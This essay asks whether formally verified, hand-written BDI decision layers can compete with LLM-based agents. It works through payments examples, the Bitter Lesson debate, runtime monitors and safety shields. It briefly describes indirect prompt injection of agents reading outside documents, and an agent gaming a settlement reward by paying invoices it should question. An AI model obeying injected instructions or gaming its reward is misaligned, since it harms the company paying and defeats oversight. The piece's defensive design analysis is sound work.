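# Can verified, hand-written decision layers stay competitive with open-ended learned agents?

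## What a verified hand-written decision layer is and what it competes with

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, satellites that handle their own faults, and software that pays a company's invoices. Engineers can build the part that decides in two broad ways. They can write the choices beforehand as plans or rules, which are held in a part of the system called the authored decision layer. Or they can use a trained model, today usually a large language model with access to software tools, that works out its own course of action as it goes.

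Writing choices down as a small set of rules suits formal verification, which means proving mathematically that every behaviour of a program meets a specification. A specification is a precise statement, usually in logic, of what the system must always or never do. Testing, by contrast, checks only a sample of the program's behaviours. But somebody has to write the rules, and the system can do only what they provide for. These limitations look more serious now that learned agents handle so many tasks nobody wrote rules for.

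### Beliefs, goals and stored plans

Much of the work on verified decision layers concerns BDI agents, programs built around beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff (1995) turned the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan into a logic and a practical program design. In these programs, beliefs, desires and intentions are ordinary data structures. A belief is an entry in a store of things the program currently treats as true, a desire is a state of affairs for it to bring about, and an intention is a plan it has started to carry out. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes beliefs as a view of the surroundings that may be partial or inaccurate.

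The agent's plan library contains what it knows how to do. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) explains that each plan has a trigger (the goal or event that makes it relevant), a context (a condition on beliefs that must hold before it can start) and a body (a sequence of actions and subgoals). *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives the example of a plan triggered by the goal "eat". The context is that the agent believes it has money and no food. The body is to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and record the belief that it has eaten.

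The agent uses this library in a loop called the reasoning cycle. It reads its sensors and messages, updates its beliefs, and records each change or new goal as an event. It picks one event, looks up the plans with a matching trigger, discards those whose context is false, and selects one of the rest. It puts that plan's body on a stack of unfinished steps, then takes the next step from a stack and starts the cycle again. If the step is an action, such as buying food, another component performs it. If it is a subgoal, such as getting to the shop, it becomes a new event, and the agent searches the library for a plan to achieve it. In Rao and Georgeff's version, the agent also drops goals that it has achieved or now believes impossible.

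This loop does not create plans; Agiollo and Omicini note that in most BDI systems, programmers fix them in advance. An agent could in principle use a theorem prover to reason from its beliefs and goals, but nobody can bound how long that would take, and an agent in a changing world has to act in time. Rao and Georgeff therefore proposed keeping provers for offline analysis and giving the running agent ready-made plans. This made BDI agents fast and left them with a limited set of choices that people can read.

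### Where the layer sits

A plan library is poorly suited to steering an aircraft through gusts, so Fisher and colleagues describe a layered architecture, which they found increasingly common in autonomous systems. The bottom layer is the hardware that interacts with the world, such as sensors, motors and propulsion. Above it is continuous control, such as an autopilot, and at the top is a symbolic agent that makes the high-level choices. In an unmanned aircraft, the agent chooses a destination and the autopilot flies there. The agent intervenes again if the destination changes or something goes wrong.

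The split lets engineers match the method of assurance to the component. They test the hardware in real conditions, analyse the controller with mathematics and simulation, and formally verify only the agent. This works because the agent's decisions rarely depend on exact sensor values. They depend mainly on whether a value has crossed a threshold, which is a yes/no question. In the satellite software described in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a separate component converts readings such as "fuel pressure is 65.3" into discrete facts such as "this thruster is broken", and the agent receives only those facts.

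This design can use machine learning for lower-level tasks. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. A BDI agent chooses the next waypoint, while neural networks do narrower jobs such as classifying images.

### How the AJPF model checker explores an agent

Model checking is a formal verification method in which a tool explores every state a program or model can reach and checks whether the specification holds. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) reviews early work on BDI agents, which translated agent programs into the input language of SPIN, a general-purpose model checker. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) instead runs the agent program itself, usually one written in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language whose interpreter is written in Java. AJPF runs that interpreter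 inside a special Java virtual machine, which marks every point where execution could branch, follows one branch until it ends or reaches a state already visited, then backs up and follows the next. If any branch violates the specification, AJPF returns that run as a counterexample.

BDI languages generally contain no randomness of their own. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) identifies two sources of branching in agent programs: the order in which several agents take their turns, and the information that reaches an agent from outside. Only the outside information matters for a single agent. The engineer lists every perception and message that could affect the program, then writes a stand-in environment that supplies a random combination of them each time the agent acts. AJPF treats each random choice as a branching point and checks every combination of these inputs, so the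 engineer doesn't need a theory of how the world behaves. In one of the manual's tutorials, AJPF checks that the medic robot in a two-robot rescue team never believes "bad". It generates 2,055 states in 14 seconds and finds no error.

Specifications for AJPF combine statements about the agent with statements about time. B stands for "the agent believes", A for "the agent's last action was", G for goals and I for intentions. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Fisher and colleagues used this language to check an unmanned aircraft's agent against parts of the British Rules of the Air. They wrote the rule against taxiing without permission as □(B taxiing → B clearance given), which means that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance.

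### A payments agent with eight belief states

The same kind of rule suits an office task such as settling invoices. Suppose an agent has three yes/no beliefs: the invoice matches an order, someone has approved the payment, and the amount is over a set limit. These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 belief states, and the four plans in the library together determine what the agent does in each one.

| Invoice matched | Payment approved | Over limit | Action |
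|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | pay |
| yes | yes | yes | refer to a manager |
| yes | no | no | ask for approval |
| yes | no | yes | ask for approval |
| no | yes | no | query the supplier |
| no | yes | yes | query the supplier |
| no | no | no | query the supplier |
| no | no | yes | query the supplier |

The specification is "never pay unless you believe the payment is approved", or □(A pay → B approved). The stand-in environment gives the agent one of the eight combinations, and the checker checks all eight. The agent pays in only one of them, and there it believes the payment is approved, so the property holds.

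Suppose a programmer wants small invoices to go through faster and adds a plan at the top of the list that pays any matched invoice whose amount is under the limit. The checker reaches the state "matched, not approved, under limit", finds a payment there, and returns that run as a counterexample. A careful reader of the table would also have caught this error.

The checker is more useful for catching a subtler mistake. Suppose the programmer changes the plan for large invoices from "refer to a manager" to "ask a manager to confirm, then pay". The mistake is easy to miss because the plan's context includes approval. However, the agent tests a context only when a plan starts, and somebody may withdraw the approval while the agent is asking the manager. The checker covers this case because it supplies a new combination of beliefs after each action. If every other action closes the case, there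 are fifteen possible runs, of which seven end after one action and eight go through the manager. In four of those eight, the agent pays while believing that the payment is not approved. The programmer can fix this by replacing the last step with a subgoal, "release payment", whose only plan has approval as its context. The agent then tests the belief again just before it pays.

Errors of this kind occur in real code. Dennis and colleagues had already tested their satellite software in simulation and on physical test rigs when model checking exposed gaps in how it handled rapidly changing information. In one case, the agent had abandoned a manoeuvre and then learned of another broken thruster. The team added plans to cover such cases. Their method makes the same simplifying assumption as the repaired payments agent: reasoning takes no time, so beliefs change only while the agent acts. Scaling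 is also difficult, because each added yes/no belief doubles the number of combinations.

An agent can also satisfy a "never" rule by doing nothing, so one with no payment plan would pass this check. Engineers therefore add "eventually" properties, for example that the agent will eventually pay any invoice it believes is matched, approved and under the limit. These properties usually hold only under assumptions about the rest of the system. Dennis and colleagues proved that a satellite eventually believes it is in position, but they had to assume that the planning component returns a plan and that carrying out the plan works.

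### The proof covers choices, not outcomes

Suppose a fraudster forges an approval and the component that reads incoming documents classifies it as genuine. The agent then holds the belief "approved" and sends money to the wrong place. It has still met its specification, and the proof remains valid, because both concern only what the agent does given its beliefs.

This type of verification is deliberately limited to what the agent believes. A conventional safety property has the form □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. Fisher and colleagues give two reasons for the change. Nobody has a complete model of the real world, so nobody can prove what an action will lead to. People also judge one another by a similar standard. A pilot who weighs all the available information and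 competently takes the safest option has behaved safely, even if an instrument was faulty.

Getting from choices to outcomes takes an extra premise. For the payments agent, the premise would be that whenever the agent believes a payment is approved, it is. Together with the verified property, this implies that the agent makes only approved payments. Dennis and colleagues do the same for a search robot. They first prove that the robot either believes it sees a survivor or visits every square of a small grid. To conclude that it will find the survivor, they must assume that its sensors and motors work and that the survivor stays put. The proof needs the last assumption because a moving survivor might never be in the same square as the robot at the same time.

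The method makes such assumptions explicit, but its value depends on whether they are true. An accident investigator gains a good deal from knowing that an aircraft's agent never knowingly chose a dangerous option. A company that has paid a forged invoice gains less, because learning which component failed doesn't recover the money. If a language model reads the invoices, most of the remaining risk lies in that model, which the proof doesn't cover. The rule may also be the wrong one. Dennis and Fisher's *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* distinguishes verification, which compares a system with its specification, from validation, which checks whether the system meets real needs. The rule about approval doesn't cover duplicate invoices, so an agent that pays the same bill twice could still satisfy it.

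### The open-ended learned agent

The rival design, the open-ended learned agent, has no plan library. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) describe its loop in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The agent receives a partial observation of its surroundings and updates a memory. A language model then generates a reasoning trace, a piece of text that works out what to do. The trace Z is sampled from a probability distribution, P(Z | M, O), where M is the memory and O the observation. The agent uses the trace to choose an action, calls a tool to carry it out, and feeds the result into the next round.

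A learned agent given the invoices can read a supplier's letter explaining that two bills have been merged, search old emails for the agreement, and draft a reply, even if nobody foresaw the case. Arunkumar and colleagues contrast this with older symbolic agents, which were often robust in situations their designers had planned for but brittle in others. Learned agents draw on the general knowledge in a pretrained model and can often take on a new kind of task with little or no task-specific training.

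The same flexibility makes these agents hard to verify. A checker like AJPF needs a finite list of inputs and a program that responds to each in a definite way. These agents accept any text as input, and their decisions are sampled from a model with billions of learned parameters. They also make different kinds of errors. Arunkumar and colleagues discuss hallucination in action, where a model's false statement leads to a wrong action, such as a bad file edit, and indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent obeys them. A payments agent is an obvious target for injection because the invoices it reads come from outside.

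In practice the two designs overlap. Arunkumar and colleagues report a major shift towards what they call controllable orchestration, in which developers specify the permitted steps and the points where a human must approve, and the model makes the local decisions. This is an authored layer, though usually one without a proof. Agiollo and Omicini see a drift the other way. They say builders of learned agents are discarding concepts such as belief and intention as unnecessary, which they consider harmful to sound software engineering. They are advocates of the BDI approach, but their complaint is also evidence that many builders get by without it.

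### Three jobs for the layer

A hand-written layer can relate to a learned component in three ways, and a proof about the layer has a different value in each.

A verified hand-written layer can make the decisions itself. This is how the satellite agent, the nuclear rover and the inspection robot in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) work. In the inspection robot, a Gwendolen agent makes the high-level choices and AJPF checks them. Learned components supply perceptions or carry out instructions. The proof then covers every high-level choice the system makes, but the system can do only what its developers put in the plan library.

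A verified decision layer can filter decisions made elsewhere. For example, a language model might handle the accounts inbox and propose payments, while the layer blocks any proposal that lacks approval. A component that checks each proposed action before it takes effect is called a runtime monitor. The set of states and actions proved to meet the specification is called a verified envelope, and the learned agent may act freely within it. Dennis and colleagues' cruise-control agent also does some filtering, in this case of a human driver's requests. When the driver asks for more speed, the agent accelerates only if it believes the car is a safe distance from the one in front. AJPF verified that rule, □(A accelerate → B safe), which has the same form as the payments rule. A filter leaves the learned agent's range of skills mostly intact, but it has to get its beliefs from a source that the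 learned agent does not control. If the language model itself reports whether a payment is approved, the filter has no independent evidence of approval.

The layer can also stay inactive until the other component fails, then take over. If the language model crashes, repeats itself or meets a case it cannot handle, the layer freezes payments and calls a person. The 2013 architecture does something similar. Its agent steps back in when it detects an irregularity in the continuous controller's operation, and the satellite agent can switch to a second fuel line when the first one ruptures. A proof about such a layer does not cover the time before the handover. It also depends on the layer detecting the failure, and the layer's belief about that, like its other beliefs, can be false or late.

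### What "competitive" means

Whether such a layer is competitive depends on how a system that has one compares with a learned agent that does not, on four measures. Task success is the share of tasks a system does correctly, and range is the variety of tasks it can attempt. The other two are the computing, delay and human attention each task involves, and the work of building, checking and updating the system. Arunkumar and colleagues use a similar list for learned agents (cost, latency, accuracy, security and stability) but leave out the labour of writing and proving rules, which may be the largest part of the effort a verified layer requires.

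Conformance, which the decision layer is meant to provide, is the share of tasks a system completes or ends without breaking any specification. It is measured separately from task success. A payments agent that refuses every invoice has perfect conformance and no task success, so a buyer can infer little about one measure from a high score on the other.

A hand-written decision layer has an advantage at run time, because looking up a stored plan takes far less computing than generating a page of reasoning. Verification doesn't slow the running agent either, as Luckcuck and colleagues point out, because AJPF does it before deployment. The development effort is harder to estimate. Rao and Georgeff report that when the builders of an air-combat simulator replaced FORTRAN rules with BDI plans, the time to change a pilot's tactics fell from two months to less than a day. But that compares BDI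 plans with older hand-written code, and it doesn't include time for verification, which Dennis and Fisher, who have spent years on it, call "difficult and time-consuming". A learned agent can often start on a new task once someone has written its instructions and connected its tools.

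## The case that general learned agents will outgrow hand-written layers

People who expect learned agents to displace hand-written layers often cite Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. His two-page essay is about AI research as a whole and does not discuss verified layers or language-model agents, so applying it to them requires further argument.

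### Sutton's argument

Sutton argues from three premises:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so soon after a typical research project ends, researchers have far more of it.
2. Search (working through large numbers of possibilities) and learning keep improving as they get more computation.
3. Knowledge that researchers build in by hand improves results at first. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge makes it harder to benefit from extra computation.

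He concludes that general methods based on search and learning eventually win by a large margin.

The evidence comes from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed ones.

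Sutton also argues that the pattern should hold elsewhere, because the ways people think about space, objects or other agents are endlessly complex, as the world is. He concludes that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them. A plan library is a clear example of what he advises against. The payments agent's four plans record what a programmer already knew about invoices, and the agent cannot learn more.

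The third premise is the most open to dispute. The scientist Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue also judged positions using about 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. AlphaZero, a later program that learned the game from its rules alone, fits Sutton's account better, but Nielsen guesses that its approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He also objects that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. So a company choosing payments software for the next five years could accept Sutton's argument and still be right to buy the hand-written system.

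### Structure that a better model no longer needs

Applied to agents, the argument is that structure which helps a weak model holds back a strong one. In 2025, the software developer Lance Martin described how this happened to a program he had written to research questions on the web. His 2024 version followed a fixed workflow because language models were unreliable at calling software tools at the time. One model call split the request into report sections, others researched and wrote the sections in parallel, and the program joined the results.

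Within months, models had become much better at calling tools, but the workflow had no way to use tools. It also split every request into sections, whether or not that suited the question. Martin replaced it with agents that planned their own research, but each agent still wrote its own section, and the reports were still disjointed. He then moved all the writing into a single final step. The resulting system scored 43.5 on Deep Research Bench, a test of such programs, and ranked in the top ten. Martin's account explains how the structure became an obstacle, but he gives no scores for the earlier versions, so it doesn't show how much the structure lowered performance.

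Martin draws on a rule from Hyung Won Chung, a researcher at OpenAI, that developers should add the structure that current computation and data require and remove it later. The payments agent shows why that might be good advice. Its library sends every unmatched invoice back to the supplier, which is prudent if the model reading the invoices is weak. A stronger model could find the email that explains a merged bill, but the agent would still send the invoice back because no plan in the library uses that email. Martin also advises developers to make structure easy to remove. That is harder with a verified layer, because they must rerun the checker after every change and perhaps revise the specification.

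If better models need less structure, the harness (the prompts, tools and control code around a model) should matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compiles results on fixing software faults. With GPT-4o, the share of faults fixed ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, a spread of about 16 points. The spread was 20 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33.6% to 53.6%) and about 4 points with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 (73.2% to 77.6%). Some of the narrowing may be because the survey covers fewer harnesses for the newest models. But with Opus 4.5, a harness of roughly 100 lines came within a point of a far more elaborate one.

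*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compares models' scores in single-domain tests with their scores as general agents. Most scored 10% to 30% lower as general agents, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 7% lower. Doing well in the single-domain tests didn't guarantee a small drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best at reasoning tasks in those tests but lost more than 60% of its score as a general agent.

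Hand-made structure may also limit what a model can do. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five harnesses that all used GPT-4o on the same 300 software faults. The best harness fixed 147 faults, but 184 were fixed by at least one of the five. *ReCreate* treats the 37-fault difference as a loss caused by human design and proposes that agents improve their own harnesses. The figure probably overstates the loss, because five attempts with a single harness would also fix more faults than one attempt.

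The best evidence against removing all structure comes from *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026). Rodionov compared a general agent with one whose control code he had written for ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The specialised agent received no extra rules or solutions. Its code organised past observations by level and attempt, required a written description of how the game works, and decided when to restart. The specialised agent still beat the general one, including when both used GPT-5.6-sol, the newer of the two models he tested.

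Rodionov then told the general agent never to restart a game and had a short script do so whenever the game was over. This closed roughly 34% to 60% of the gap, even though the agent's instructions had already described the convention. The experiments do not separate the effect of better control from that of extra computation, so the script may have helped partly by making the agent work longer. Better models seem to reduce the value of such hand-written rules without yet eliminating it.

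### Why each extra plan covers less

A second argument for learned agents is that nobody can write enough plans. Its force depends on how often unusual cases come up, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose an agent may meet a million types of situation, and their frequencies follow a Zipf distribution: the second most common type comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If programmers write one plan per type, starting with the most common, then *n* plans cover this share of cases:

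(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000)

For 1,000 plans the top sum is about 7.49 and the bottom one about 14.39, which gives 52%.

| Plans written | Share of cases covered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of plans adds about 16 percentage points. If a plan takes an hour to write and check, going from 68% to 84% takes another 90,000 hours, or about 45 working years. Reaching 99% takes about 866,000 plans in total. Verification also becomes harder, because telling more situations apart requires more beliefs.

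The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If frequency instead falls with the square of the rank, so that the second type is a quarter as common as the first, 1,000 plans cover 99.9% of cases. A satellite's thruster faults may be closer to this pattern, and a company's inbox closer to the earlier one.

One plan can also cover many types of situation. The payments agent's four plans cover every possible invoice, because one of them sends any invoice the other three don't match back to the supplier. But the library has no *good* response to an unusual invoice. The coverage argument is therefore about task success. It does not show that the agent will do something forbidden in an unusual case, which the proof rules out for any case the agent's beliefs can describe.

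Rare cases are a problem for learned agents as well. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, observes that language also follows a Zipf distribution. Training data covers the common patterns almost automatically but leaves a long tail of rare ones uncovered. Developers don't know which patterns the model has missed, so they fix failures one at a time. A plan library's gaps are easier to find, because people can read its list of plans. A learned agent will often handle a rare case better than a catch-all plan would, but nobody can predict which rare cases it will get wrong.

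### Systems that act and systems that advise

Gwern Branwen makes an economic case for giving AI systems more freedom in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A "tool AI" only gives information or advice, and a person decides whether to act on it. An "agent AI" acts on its own. Branwen expects agents to win even if tools are safer, partly because of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process can save no more time than that step takes. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast, but a rival firm can avoid that limit by removing the person.

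People may also become less useful for checking machines' decisions. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program. At first, human judgement added a good deal to the program's. By about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Agents may also learn more than tools do, because they can choose what to try next. AlphaGo, a Go program, first learned to predict moves from human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

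These arguments are stronger against a layer that relies on people than against one that runs automatically. Suppose a learned agent takes 20 seconds to process an invoice and a manager takes two minutes to approve it. Even an infinitely fast agent would cut the total time by only a seventh. If an automatic rule that takes a millisecond replaces the manager, the check takes about 1/20,000 of the total time, so by Amdahl's law, removing it would save the company almost no time. The delay returns if the rule refers many invoices to a manager.

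Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose only to give advice, so it should do at least as well as a tool. By the same reasoning, an unrestricted agent should do at least as well as a restricted one, since it could follow the restrictions voluntarily. Branwen adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when not to act. In Rodionov's experiment, the general agent could have restarted games exactly as the script did, yet it scored lower without the script.

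The condition is especially hard to meet for rare, expensive mistakes. A company can't let its agent pay hundreds of forged invoices to teach it to avoid them. The ICLR post makes a similar point about training a customer-service chatbot on real customers, who would suffer from its errors. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of extreme losses may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure towards autonomy to continue.

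### Human design inside learned systems

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learned systems still depend on human design, but in different places. People designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, so the networks didn't have to learn this from scratch. People also choose the training method and label the data. One network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error Brooks blames on its lack of any built-in way to judge an object's true colour. Collecting enough labelled images to teach it this would also build in human knowledge. Brooks concludes that a fair comparison has to count everything each approach requires, including this labour.

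The ICLR post argues that scaling up language models has increased their dependence on human knowledge, because the models need text that people have written. A chess program, by contrast, can generate its own games.

Brooks's reply refutes the strong reading of Sutton's third premise, in which built-in human knowledge always becomes an obstacle. But it does little to support verified layers. A well-chosen training set reflects human design, but it isn't a list of choices that a model checker can explore. Companies could accept everything Brooks wrote and still replace their plan libraries with learned agents.

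Brooks also disputes the premise that computation will keep getting cheaper rapidly. He cites chip designers who believed that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. Nielsen expected a slowdown too, but thought that computing power per unit of cost might still grow a millionfold over a few decades. A slowdown would delay the outcome Sutton predicts but wouldn't refute his conclusion, because he gives no date for it.

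### What Sutton has said about language models since 2025

Sutton doubts that language models are the general method his essay predicts will win. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, he says that they clearly use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of methods built on human knowledge losing to more general ones. He also describes the bitter lesson as an empirical observation about one 70-year period, which need not hold for the next 70.

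Sutton took a similar position in 2026 in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They improved enormously with scale, but he thinks the finite supply of human text will hold them back. He mainly objects that their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, stay fixed during use. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent has to keep learning about the part of the world it is in. This argument counts against both fixed plan libraries and fixed language models. Sutton also says that prior knowledge and learning do not conflict in principle, but that in practice people attached to prior knowledge have tended to neglect learning.

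Sutton has since acted on these views. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left the company Keen in July 2026 to build AI that learns in real time. In a talk that month, covered in the Chinese news report *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton* (Hu, 2026), he repeated that agents should make their own discoveries instead of having human ones built in. He also conceded that nobody can yet build his proposed design in full and that artificial general intelligence may be five, ten or even twenty years away.

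Anyone who cites Sutton to show that today's language-model agents will outgrow hand-written layers must therefore assume that these models are the kind of general method he had in mind, which he denies. His own alternative, an agent that keeps learning, is no more favorable to plan libraries. It would also be harder to assure than a language model, because its behavior may change after testing.

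### Goals that nobody can measure

Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, accepts much of Sutton's history but argues that success can be checked in each of the examples. Chess and Go have a clear winner, and people can compare a transcript with a recording or a label with a picture. Learning works well when a program can measure success and has plenty of data. Breunig was responding to Ethan Mollick, who had suggested that companies might train agents on examples of good results without understanding their own procedures. Breunig replies that most organisations struggle to define what they want, and that people soon learn to game the measures these organisations adopt.

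More computation makes an agent better at whatever its developers reward, which limits the premise that learning keeps improving with computation. If a company rewards the payments agent for the number of invoices it settles, a more capable agent may find ways to settle invoices that it should have questioned. The objection is somewhat weaker for pretrained language models, because they can follow a loosely worded instruction without a numerical score for that task. But their developers still have to judge whether the results are good.

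The reply is also a problem for hand-written layers, since a company that can't define a good outcome may also struggle to write a specification. But prohibitions are often easier to write than complete goals. The rule "Never pay without approval" is clear even in a company that couldn't say exactly what a good accounts department does.

Breunig also offers a counterexample from chess. Leela, a program that learned the game from little more than its rules, had overtaken Stockfish, which used a hand-written method to judge positions. The Stockfish team replaced that method with a learned network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest, kept their efficient search, and beat Leela. This shows that a careful hybrid can beat a larger, more general learned system. It is weaker evidence for hand-written decisions, because the new method of judging positions was learned, and search is one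 of the two methods Sutton recommends.

### Gaining capability and limiting action

A third reply to Sutton is that limits on action can be useful even though general methods are the best way to gain capability. His historical examples are all contests that the more capable system won, so they didn't test whether a capable system should have restrictions. AlphaZero did without human chess strategy, but its developers still gave it the rules, so it never had to learn which moves were legal. Nielsen makes a related point about operating systems and pocket calculators, which programmers build from explicit code. Coding agents can now write such software, but the result is still explicit code that a person or a checker can examine.

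According to this reply, hand-written layers could survive even if all three premises are true. How far the reply succeeds depends on the layer's job. If the layer makes the decisions itself, its plans limit what the system can do, and Sutton's argument applies in full. If it only filters proposed payments, it needs to recognise a payment and check whether someone has approved it, but it doesn't need a plan for every kind of letter that might lead to one. A layer that takes over after a failure restricts the learned agent even less.

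A filter can still limit what a learned agent gets done. Suppose the agent correctly identifies a merged invoice as due, but the manager who should approve it is on holiday. The filter blocks the payment, the supplier waits, and the company may lose a discount. A more capable model doesn't remove this problem and may make it worse, because more of the payments the filter blocks will be correct.

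## The case that a small verified envelope is enough for high-stakes actions

Supporters of a small verified envelope accept that learned agents will handle most tasks. They would let a language model read, search, plan and draft freely, and verify only a thin layer that checks the few actions that could do serious harm. This layer can be less capable than the model because it only has to recognise dangerous actions and block them.

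### Why the verified part has to stay small

In the interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked Fisher how an agent with 100,000 logical rules would compare with a learned model of 100,000 nodes. Fisher, whose work on layered architectures put a verified agent on top of unverified controllers, replied that high-level rules stay fairly readable as they multiply, but the methods for proving things about them do not scale so well. He thought verifying a very large agent would probably be infeasible, so he wanted to keep the agent as small as possible. He hoped a good logical language would reduce the 100,000 rules to 1,000, or even 100.

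A decision layer that is easy to read can still be hard to prove correct. Suppose a payments assistant tracks 40 yes/no facts about each case. A person can read the list in a minute, but the facts have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations. A filter that needs only six of those facts has 64 combinations to check.

A short list of rules also makes refusals easy to explain. Luckcuck and colleagues propose that a nuclear inspector could ask their rover why it can't go to a certain waypoint. The agent would dry-run the instruction, find the rule that blocks it, and report that the waypoint is too close to a storage drum. A payments filter could explain a blocked payment to a manager in the same way.

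Fisher mentions that some robot builders were adding a "monitor" or "governor" that assesses each proposed action before the robot takes it. He regards this as another agent making high-level decisions, in this case about which actions to allow, so his methods should apply to it too. His own design gives the verified agent more power, because it chooses between plans that other components produce. The envelope view only requires a verified agent that can veto actions.

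### Actions that nobody can undo

If engineers can verify only a small part of a system, the usual answer is to verify the actions whose mistakes are hardest to undo. An agent that handles invoices may take dozens of steps to settle one, such as searching old emails, opening attachments and drafting a reply. If it gets one of these wrong, somebody can delete the draft or repeat the search. If it pays a fraudster, the money may be gone. A guarantee matters far more for the payment than for the search, so it need cover only the payment, and the learned agent can act without restriction everywhere else.

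If all payments go through one piece of software, a check there covers every payment, whatever kind of letter prompted it. The objection that nobody can write enough plans is therefore weak here.

The argument assumes that engineers can tell which actions are irreversible, but an action that is easy to reverse can still cause irreversible harm. For example, a change to a supplier's bank details in the company's records is easy to undo, yet it could send the next properly approved payment to a criminal. The filter therefore has to protect the records it relies on as well as the payment itself. Critics doubt that anyone can list all such routes to harm in advance.

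### How a shield decides what to block

The simplest filter blocks an action only if its immediate result would break a rule, and sometimes that is too late. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car heading towards a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. They compute a filter, called a shield, that plans ahead for such cases. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) traces the idea to work by Bloem and others in 2015.

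To build a shield, engineers need a specification and a simplified model of the system's surroundings. The model lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and every state that could follow each action. It doesn't need probabilities, but it must include everything that can really happen.

The shield keeps the system inside an envelope, W. A state belongs to W if it is safe and the agent has at least one action after which every possible next state is also in W. More than one set of states can have this property, and W is the largest of them. If Next(s, a) stands for all the states that could follow action a in state s, and ⊆ means "lies entirely within", then:

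- every state s in W is safe and has some action a for which Next(s, a) ⊆ W;
- in state s, the shield permits exactly those actions a for which Next(s, a) ⊆ W.

A program can work out W by elimination, even though the definition looks circular. It starts with all the safe states and deletes any state in which no action is certain to lead to a state still on the list. Each deletion may leave other states without such an action, so the program repeats the process until a pass deletes nothing. With a finite number of states, it eventually stops, and the states that remain are W.

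The shield therefore always leaves an agent in W at least one permitted action, and as long as the agent takes only permitted actions, it stays in W and never breaks the rule. Outside W, no strategy guarantees safety, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Suppose an account holds 100 and must never fall below a reserve of 20. One debit of 10 is due and could go out at any time, and no money is coming in. The agent proposes a payment of 75. That would leave 25, which is above the reserve, so a one-step check would allow it. But the debit would then take the balance to 15, and the agent could not prevent it.

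The elimination procedure catches this. On the first pass, the program deletes every state in which the debit is outstanding and the balance is below 30, because the debit could take the balance below 20. The second pass deletes nothing, since the agent can stay within the remaining states by paying nobody. W therefore contains the states with a balance of at least 30 while the debit is outstanding and at least 20 afterwards. The agent may pay any amount that leaves 30 or more, so the limit is 70.

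| Proposed payment | Balance after payment | Balance after debit | One-step check | Envelope check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 30 | pass | pass |
| 70 | 30 | 20 | pass | pass |
| 75 | 25 | 15 | pass | block |
| 85 | 15 | 5 | block | block |

A fixed cap of 70 on each payment would not give the same protection. Two payments of 45 would both pass and leave the account with 10. The shield would permit the first, which leaves 55, and then lower the limit to 25.

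Many rules for office agents need no planning ahead. An agent can always comply with "never pay without approval" by not paying, so every state is in W and the shield only has to check for approval at the moment of payment. Computing W is necessary only where a harmless-looking action can make a later breach unavoidable.

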